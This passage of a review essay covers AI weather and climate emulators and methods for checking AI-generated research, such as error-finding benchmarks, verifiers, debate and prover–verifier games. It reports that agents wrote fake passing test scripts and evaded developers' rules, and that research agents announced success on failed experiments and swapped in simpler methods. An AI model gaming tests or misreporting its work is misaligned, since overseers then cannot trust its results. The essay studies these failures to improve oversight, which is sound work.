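Progress on cyclones has been clearer. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN, a Google DeepMind model, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. However, the peak winds it predicted were too weak. After the researchers allowed for the overall difference in strength, FGN's winds and central pressures varied together much as they do in ECMWF's analyses, even though its training had scored the two separately.

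The winds are too weak because the analyses have grid points about 28 km apart, too far to capture a cyclone's strongest winds. Even a network that reproduced the analyses perfectly would have this error. Alet and colleagues addressed this by also training a network on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicts a storm's strength better than the specialised high-resolution model used by American forecasters. Five days ahead, its average error in position is 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Overall, it gives at least a day's extra warning at the same accuracy, about as much as forecasters had gained in the previous decade.

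The repair came from better training data, which fits the explanation that Hassanzadeh and colleagues give for the missing butterfly effect. The repair doesn't show that the model could forecast a cyclone stronger than any on record. Researchers could test this by repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment with the strongest storms removed from both the analyses and the cyclone records.

### Testing a climate model before 2080

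A climate emulator is a network trained to imitate a physics-based climate model, or the past weather in ERA5, using much less computation. Gavin Schmidt's *AI and climate modeling update* (2026) reports that emulators are already useful for filling in scenarios and running larger ensembles. Researchers can trust emulators for this work partly because they can check the results against runs of the original model.

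Climate scientists have at least three ways to test an emulator without waiting to see how the climate changes. One is to leave a level of warming out of its training data. For example, they might train it on simulations with up to 2 °C of warming, then compare its predictions for 4 °C with simulations of that much warming. The AIMIP project has run a related test by uniformly raising ocean temperatures in atmospheric emulators trained on ERA5. Schmidt reports that the emulators did well at the short-term forecasts they were designed for, but their responses to the warmer ocean varied widely and were mostly unreliable.

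Schmidt's explanation is that emulators rely on learned correlations continuing to hold. In ERA5, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a network can learn to keep temperatures much as they are. When the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, the emulator still predicts little change, while a physics-based model predicts warming. Researchers at a workshop Schmidt attended suggested training emulators on simulations in which ocean temperatures change almost at random. Such changes would be unrealistic, but they would make it harder for a network to succeed by predicting little change.

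Another test is whether a model conserves energy. Suppose a network wrongly adds 1 watt per square metre of the Earth's surface. The air above a square metre weighs about 10 tonnes and takes roughly 10 million joules to warm by 1 °C. In ten days the error would warm the air by less than 0.1 °C, which would hardly affect a weather score. In a year it would add about 3 °C if all the heat stayed in the air. Schmidt notes that many networks that score well on familiar conditions fail to conserve energy when something pushes the climate away from those conditions.

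Climate scientists can test models against real past climates. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the air contained much less carbon dioxide and ice sheets covered much of North America. Scientists can run a physics-based model under these conditions and compare the results with evidence from ice cores and sediments. Schmidt writes that today's emulators can't be tested this way. They also don't respond to carbon dioxide, so he does not count them as real climate models yet.

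None of these tests can confirm a projection for 2080. A held-out simulation comes from another model, which may be wrong. A network can conserve energy perfectly and still put the clouds in the wrong place. The ice age was cold, and the evidence from it is too sparse to show how often a particular city had violent downpours. Observations of recent warming help, but they cover only part of the range that matters.

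### Schneider's case for an auditable chain

Tapio Schneider leads the Climate Modeling Alliance, a group that builds a climate model at the California Institute of Technology. In an essay prompted by OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Schneider argues that the need to understand a prediction depends on when people can check it. If they can check it soon, as with tomorrow's weather or a protein's structure, a black box may be good enough. If they have to act before they can check it, they need an "auditable causal chain" from assumptions to outcome, with links they can test one at a time.

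Aircraft design works this way, since a manufacturer can't fly a plane before building it. Engineers calculate the airflow with numerical methods whose accuracy mathematicians have analysed, and they know when each approximation holds. By this argument, AI should be used inside a climate model whose structure people understand. For example, a network might estimate how small clouds mix the air, while established equations calculate the flow and keep track of energy. Scientists could then test the network's estimates against measurements of clouds without waiting for the climate to change.

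Schmidt writes that such hybrids remain mostly experimental, partly because the learned components sometimes give nonsensical results or make the simulation break down. In Selz and Craig's 2026 tests, NeuralGCM also lacked the butterfly effect, so including physical equations does not guarantee realistic behaviour.

AI can also help without becoming part of the model. Schmidt describes how agents translated a complete ocean model into a modern programming framework that runs on graphics processors. The physics stayed the same, so researchers can check the translation by running the old and new programs on the same problem.

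### Whether a good record is enough

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in trusting an epistemically opaque process if it reliably gives correct results. Signs of reliability include a history of success, verification and validation, results that hold up when the assumptions change, and expert judgment.

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that a model's opacity by itself does little to stop people from using it to understand the world. The greater obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models. A network that recognises skin cancer can add to doctors' understanding because they have separate evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to the disease. No such evidence supports a network said to recognise sexual orientation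 from photographs.

Weather forecasting fits Durán and Formanek's view well. A farmer has good reason to trust AIFS's rain forecast because of its past accuracy, even if no one can explain the network. But past accuracy justifies trust only in similar conditions, and AIFS's conditions changed when ECMWF upgraded its analyses. Past forecasts made mostly for ordinary days are also weak evidence of how well a model will forecast a record-breaking storm.

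Sullivan's view explains why the same network can be a good guide to some questions and a bad one to others. Hakim and Masanam's experiments connect Pangu-Weather to the known physics of tropical heating, so a meteorologist could reasonably use it to study tropical heating. Selz and Craig's experiments show that this connection to known physics fails for the growth of tiny errors. The network is equally opaque in both cases, so opacity can't explain the difference.

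A projection of 2080 can't be backed by a history of success under the same conditions, the most persuasive of Durán and Formanek's signs of reliability. Their other signs still apply, but they mostly depend on evidence about the parts of a model, which Schneider also asks for. Physics-based climate models are opaque too, but they have an advantage over today's emulators because scientists have tested many of their parts separately and know roughly where the approximations fail.

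Scientists could place some of the same trust in an emulator. If it responded to carbon dioxide, conserved energy and matched simulations of 4 °C of warming that it had not been trained on, they could reasonably use it as a fast substitute for the original model up to that level of warming. But it would probably also reproduce the original's mistakes. If the physics-based model simulated clouds wrongly in a warmer world, the emulator would learn the same error, and engineers designing storm drains could not detect it by comparing the two models.

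## Using AI to check AI results as their number grows

A climate emulator can't reveal a mistake it copied from the model it imitates, and a similar problem arises when one AI system checks another. Researchers are turning to AI checkers anyway because people can't read everything AI systems now write. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote whole research papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

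### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 hypotheses, of which 200 (2%) are true. A checker, which may be a person, a program, a model or an experiment, passes 90% of the true hypotheses and 10% of the false ones. It therefore accepts 180 true hypotheses and 980 false ones. Only about 16% of the accepted hypotheses are true, even though the checker is right nine times in ten, because the agents proposed 49 false hypotheses for every true one.

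Now suppose that a second checker with the same error rates examines the 1,160 hypotheses that passed, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It passes 162 true hypotheses and 98 false ones, which raises the true share to about 62%. A third such checker would raise it to about 94%. In general, if a share p of the hypotheses is true, and each checker passes a share t of the true ones and f of the false ones, the true share after k independent checks is

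ptᵏ / (ptᵏ + (1 − p)fᵏ).

Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted hypothesis is true by t/f, which is 9 here. The odds are 1:49 before any check, 9:49 after one and 81:49 after two. Lowering f helps much more than raising t. After one check, raising t to 100% with f still at 10% would make only 17% of accepted hypotheses true, while lowering f to 1% with t still at 90% would make 65% true.

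How much a second checker helps depends on how much its mistakes differ from the first checker's. If half of the 980 false hypotheses that fooled the first checker also fool the second, 490 survive, and only 25% of the remaining hypotheses are true. If 90% fool it, 882 survive alongside the 162 true ones, and the true share is 16% again. The second checker then passes true and false hypotheses at the same rate, so its answers give no information about which are true, and it has discarded 18 true ones.

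Checking more hypotheses doesn't change these percentages if the same share of them is true. That share could fall as hypotheses get easier to produce. If agents wrote 100,000 hypotheses and still only 200 were true, 1,160 would pass two independent checks, and 162 of those (14%) would be true.

### How many errors AI models find

A checker's recall is the share of real errors that it finds, and its precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. How many false results it passes depends largely on its recall.

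In May 2025, AI models were very poor at finding errors in scientific papers. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, 32 of them serious enough for a retraction. The best of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The precision may be slightly too low, because Son and colleagues counted every reported error that was not on their list as false, though they thought it unlikely that the models had found many real ones beyond it.

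A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 29 of these errors, all in the equations or proofs of mathematics and computer science papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them with a single request, and the company's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 89.7%. PAT divides a paper into segments, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and then merges the reports and searches the web for signs of invented claims. The improvement since o3 is smaller than it looks, because Jayaram and colleagues kept only the type of error that o3 had been best at finding. They also graded less strictly than the original study, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error.

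Most other tests use planted errors, so that the experimenters know what there is to find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, planted 90 errors in AI papers and also had experts check what their program reported about published papers.

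| Test | Errors to find | Best recall | Reported errors that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 acknowledged by authors | 21.1% | 93.9% matched no known error |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted | 60.0% | 16.8%, in published papers |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 acknowledged by authors | 89.7% | Not reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 70.6% | 2.8%, in unaltered papers |
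| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81.1% | 13%, in unaltered papers |
| Litvak | 100 planted | 71% | Not measured |

The newest model in any of these tests was some months old by December 2026, so current models may find more errors. Instructions matter nearly as much as the model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, and it found 28.8% of the errors planted in astrophysics manuscripts. With detailed instructions and the same model and tools, it found 61.0%. It never downloaded the papers that each manuscript cited, although it could have. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which has to read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the false statements about them, while no other system found more than 26.7%.

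A checker can also report too many errors. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes three open models that reported "clear errors" in most of the journal articles they read, and one did so for almost every article. Such a checker would block true results along with false ones. Even accurate reports need interpretation. Bianchi and colleagues' program found at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers, and experts confirmed 263 of a sample of 316 reported mistakes. Most were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference, and rejecting every paper with a mistake would leave almost none.

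The recall figures are too low for the screening example. If every false hypothesis came with a paper containing one error, and the checker found 71% of such errors, it would pass 29% of the false hypotheses rather than 10%. Only 6% of the hypotheses it accepted would be true. Real errors may be easier or harder to find than planted ones, and nobody has reliably counted which kinds of errors are common.

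### Errors that every model misses

Litvak's results also show that different models miss some of the same errors. Each of the eleven systems in the comparison missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they should have caught all 100, but they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system raised the possibility that there were others.

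Pooling different models is still worthwhile. It raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, while running the same model three times added nothing. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models. Only about 32% of the planted errors caught by at least one of the three were caught by all three. But pooling also adds up the false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that reports ten problems per reading of a paper and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a critical one. After ten readings, someone would have to check about 100 reports to find one critical problem.

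Overlap is most likely when the same system produces and checks the work. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes using an agent to prepare programming exercises, including the tests that decide whether a solution works. The agent often wrote a test script that reported success without running real tests, because this was easier. The developers wrote fixed rules to catch such scripts, but agents found ways around the rules. The developers then added another model to read each script and confirm that it gave different results for the broken program and the repaired one. Similarly, in the A-Lab, the software that misidentified powders also decided when the robots could stop.

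### A generator and a verifier

Aletheia, a mathematical agent from Google DeepMind, checks its own work before people see it. A generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and a verifier looks for flaws. If the verifier finds any, the generator revises the proof. In February 2026 Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in the first round of First Proof, more than any other system.

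This design helps most when the generator can repair its mistakes. On a problem it can't solve, repeated attempts give it more chances to produce a false proof that the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes 10% of false proofs and the generator submits ten of them, each with a different mistake. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A proof accepted after repeated attempts may therefore deserve less confidence than one that the same verifier accepted on the first attempt.

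In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) present OSVerify, a system that divides the verifier's job into finding suspected errors and confirming them. They reason that finding an error means searching a whole proof, while confirming a suspected one means looking at one place.

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and then splits each part again, stopping early if a part is already short.
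2. An error proposer examines the whole proof and each part in turn, always with the full text available, and lists everything that might be wrong.
3. An error validator takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each suspected error.
4. OSVerify scores the proof by its most damaging suspected error, using the share of the 16 judgments that called the error serious.
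5. If the score reaches a set threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof. Otherwise the proof goes to a human expert.

Nie and colleagues set the threshold so that OSVerify rejects no more than, say, 5% of valid proofs, because valid proofs of hard problems are rare and losing one is costly. Within that limit they try to reject as many invalid proofs as possible. In the notation of the screening formula, the number of proofs that an expert has to read for each valid one found is

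1 + (1 − p)f / (pt).

For the 10,000 hypotheses this gives 6.4, which is 1,160 divided by 180.

OSVerify was compared with voting, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times. On research-level problems from First Proof, with the 5% limit, voting rejected 35.9% of invalid proofs and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. Further training of the validator raised OSVerify's rate to 62.3%. If 2% of the proofs were valid, an expert would have to read about 34 proofs for each valid one with voting, 23 with OSVerify and 20 with the trained version. Averaged over three sets of problems, OSVerify cut the number of invalid proofs that experts had to read by 46%, or by 57% with the further training.

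These results probably overstate performance somewhat, because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same proofs on which they measured performance. But they deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems beyond the checker's own ability. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they gave it, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived once the mistakes were corrected. OSVerify also found an error that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory.

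### Checking a sample

When there are too many results to check them all, people can check some and estimate how many of the rest are right. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI system that analyses data, reads the literature and writes reports in which every claim can be traced to its source. Its developers gave scientists a sample of statements from the reports, each about data analysis, the literature or interpretation, and asked them to mark each one as supported, refuted or unsure. The developers then looked into every "unsure", and if the statement had been unclear, they clarified it and asked the scientist to decide.

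The size of the sample limits what such an audit can establish. If scientists check 100 statements and find 80 supported, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all statements that are supported is about 71% to 87%. If only 20 of the 100 are interpretations and 12 of those are supported, the interval for interpretations is about 39% to 78%, too wide to be very useful. Statements from the same report may also share a mistake, so 100 statements from three reports can provide less information than 100 from different reports.

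Showing that errors are rare takes even more work. If an audit of n statements finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Finding no errors in 300 statements therefore shows only that the error rate is at most about 1%, and showing that it is at most 0.1% would take about 3,000. The required sample size hardly depends on the total, so 300 statements work about as well for auditing a million as for auditing 10,000. But the sample must be random. Outside readers of OpenAI's October mathematics chose famous problems, so this method can't extend their findings to the rest.

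An audit also does not correct the statements it leaves unchecked. Suppose that 99% of statements are correct and a report contains 50 statements. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A scientist who wants to rely on a particular report still has to check it.

### Rerunning the work

In computational research, an agent could check a study by running its code again, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that agents tested on reproducing published work were, in some settings, less accurate than random guessing. A checker that inaccurate passes false results more readily than true ones, so a result is less likely to be right after it passes the check than before.

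Agents also often lack what they need to reproduce a run. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released random seeds or execution traces. A seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, and a trace is a record of what the system did at each step. Without them, a rerun may give a different answer because the original was wrong or only because the random choices were different.

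Traces also show what a paper leaves out. If a method's accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs, a system that tries 20 seeds and reports only the best run will typically claim about 72%. Its code may be faultless, and rerunning it with the chosen seed will give 72% again, so only the trace would show the other 19 runs.

A rerun can't show that the code does what the paper says, either. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had agents built on 2025 models attempt four research projects, and three failed. The agents tended to announce success even when an experiment had plainly failed. In one of the failed projects, training had reached only 1% when it ran into time limits, and the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one. Rerunning the simpler code would give matching numbers, even though it wasn't the planned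 experiment. Checking fidelity requires someone to compare the code with the plan.

### Debate

The checkers described so far need to recognise an error when they see it, which is harder if the system being checked is much more capable than the checker. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a solution. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, a weaker judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because the opponent could point out the lie.

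A judge who can't follow a proof of a thousand steps might still be able to check one step. If one debater claims that the proof is correct, the other can point out an error in step 613, and the judge has to examine only that step. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a single written argument can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle problems in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger. In a small experiment, they had a simple image classifier identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

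Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in 2024. The debaters had read a story, and judges who had not read it answered questions about it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When weaker models were the judges, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and a program checked their quotations against the text. Scientists often have no such record to quote, especially when they disagree about an experiment that nobody has done.

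Debate rests on several assumptions. The debaters must be about equally skilled and must not cooperate, and the judge must be able to recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out. The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw, which may not be possible. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into a great many plausible smaller claims, one of which is wrong, so that neither side can tell which one.

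In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate to deal with this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how probable each smaller claim is and doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest system can do well at this without much more computing power than its opponent. Their proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion. A long argument in which every step must be correct may not be stable.

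In 2026, Nie and colleagues tried a simpler kind of debate in which copies of one model argue about whether a proof is correct. With a threshold that let every valid proof through, debate combined with voting rejected 71.2% of the invalid ones. When OSVerify's validator examined each objection separately, the figure rose to 80.8%. This supports checking objections one at a time, but the experiment did not test a weak judge with strong debaters, since all the parts used the same model.

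### Training for solutions that people can check

Prover–verifier games are meant to make a model's solutions easier to check. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced them for neural networks in 2021, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to language models in 2024, using school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training rewards a larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it plays a "sneaky" role. The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

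As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training had used the small model and not people. But they became worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky prover's solutions, which had become more persuasive. Training for legible solutions also meant solving fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct.

The method needs problems with known answers to determine which solutions to reward. Training OSVerify's validator also requires known answers. Nie and colleagues labelled its training examples with a copy of the model that could see a reference answer, and they used an error as an example of a serious one only if at least three of five judgments agreed. The validator's skill still carried over to First Proof problems it had not been trained on. The game also assumes that a solution the verifier can follow exists,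 and nobody has yet found one for the Riemann hypothesis.

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes another way to reduce what people have to read. An agent turns a scientific question into a list of assumptions, a conclusion and a Lean proof that the conclusion follows. The researcher reads only the assumptions and the conclusion. Medvedev and colleagues tried this on four small problems, such as predicting when a cup of coffee would cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. The researcher had to read at most 97 lines, while the proofs were up to 428 lines long.

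Lean verifies the reasoning in such an argument, but the assumptions still need validation. If the agent assumes the wrong rate of heat loss, the proof will still be correct, but the coffee will get cold too soon. Anyone can judge the assumptions about a cup of coffee, but for a claim about liver disease, the difficult part of the science may be in the 97 lines.

### Whether checking can keep pace

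Some researchers expect better AI models to solve the reviewing problem that AI has created. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI systems produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Luong proposes making automated verification standard, combining Lean with checks of ordinary written arguments, and hopes that methods developed in mathematics will help other sciences.

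There is good evidence that AI can help check results when the check consists of reading and reasoning. In little more than a year, AI reviewers went from finding about a fifth of acknowledged errors to finding most of the planted ones. AI models found bugs in proof-checking kernels, helped readers find problems in a 940-page human proof within hours, and helped people shorten and explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI review is also cheap. Litvak paid about 30 cents a paper for the model that caught the most errors. Jayaram and colleagues estimate that three leading AI conferences will receive about 74,000 submissions in 2026. At Litvak's price, reviewing them all would cost roughly $22,000.

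The estimate for those submissions is 63% above the 2025 figure, which shows how fast the work is growing. Somebody has to decide which of the AI reviewers' complaints are right. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had used PAT before submitting to two conferences. More than 90% found it helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its comments were mostly or entirely factual. An author can dismiss a false complaint about their own proof fairly quickly, but a referee who does not know the proof may need hours, and the number of referees does not grow with the number of papers. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Of the mathematics flags raised on unaltered papers, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

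Experiments are a firmer limit. A better model can choose a more informative experiment, which may save a lot of time, but the experiment still takes as long as before. Google DeepMind concludes that the gap between proposing and validating is widening in most fields. The optimistic and pessimistic expectations may therefore both be right, for different kinds of result. Verification will probably keep improving as models do, except for errors that all the models share, but validation will depend on how many experiments laboratories can do.

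Governments and companies are paying for more laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory in London's Francis Crick Institute and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped to produce. The company also recommends that governments build shared facilities where researchers can book time, as physicists do at national laboratories. According to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories and Periodic Labs has raised $300 million. They add that several of the best-funded companies have published little peer-reviewed evidence of what their systems can do.

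Extra testing capacity helps little without a way to choose which hypotheses to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 260 of the 10,000 hypotheses. If it picks them at random, it can expect to find about 5 true ones, and doubling its capacity would add only 5 more. If it instead tests the 260 that passed two independent checkers, it will find 162.

*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes ways to decide which claims to test, a process it calls triage. It suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on whether a claim will hold up, along with statistical thresholds and software that looks for anomalies. Each claim would carry a label showing how thoroughly people had checked it, and the label would change as evidence came in. The argument relies partly on a figure of 21% for current AI systems' recall, which matches o3's 2025 result and is out of date. But the proposals don't depend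 on that figure, because even a checker with 80% recall leaves far more to test than laboratories can manage.

A prediction market can pay out only when somebody runs the experiment, so it can't settle bets on claims that go untested because the market helped rank them low. Software that looks for anomalies may flag a real discovery, because it can look as odd as a mistake. Labels are the easiest part to adopt and would be useful immediately, because they would show readers whether a claim had passed a check by a language model, a proof check by a Lean kernel or an experiment in another laboratory.

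Laboratories should also test some of the hypotheses that the checkers reject, to learn how many true ones are being lost. In the example, the two checkers reject 9,740 hypotheses, of which 38 are true. A laboratory that tested 100 of these at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no true ones, and might wrongly conclude that the checkers had rejected none. It would have to test more than 700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
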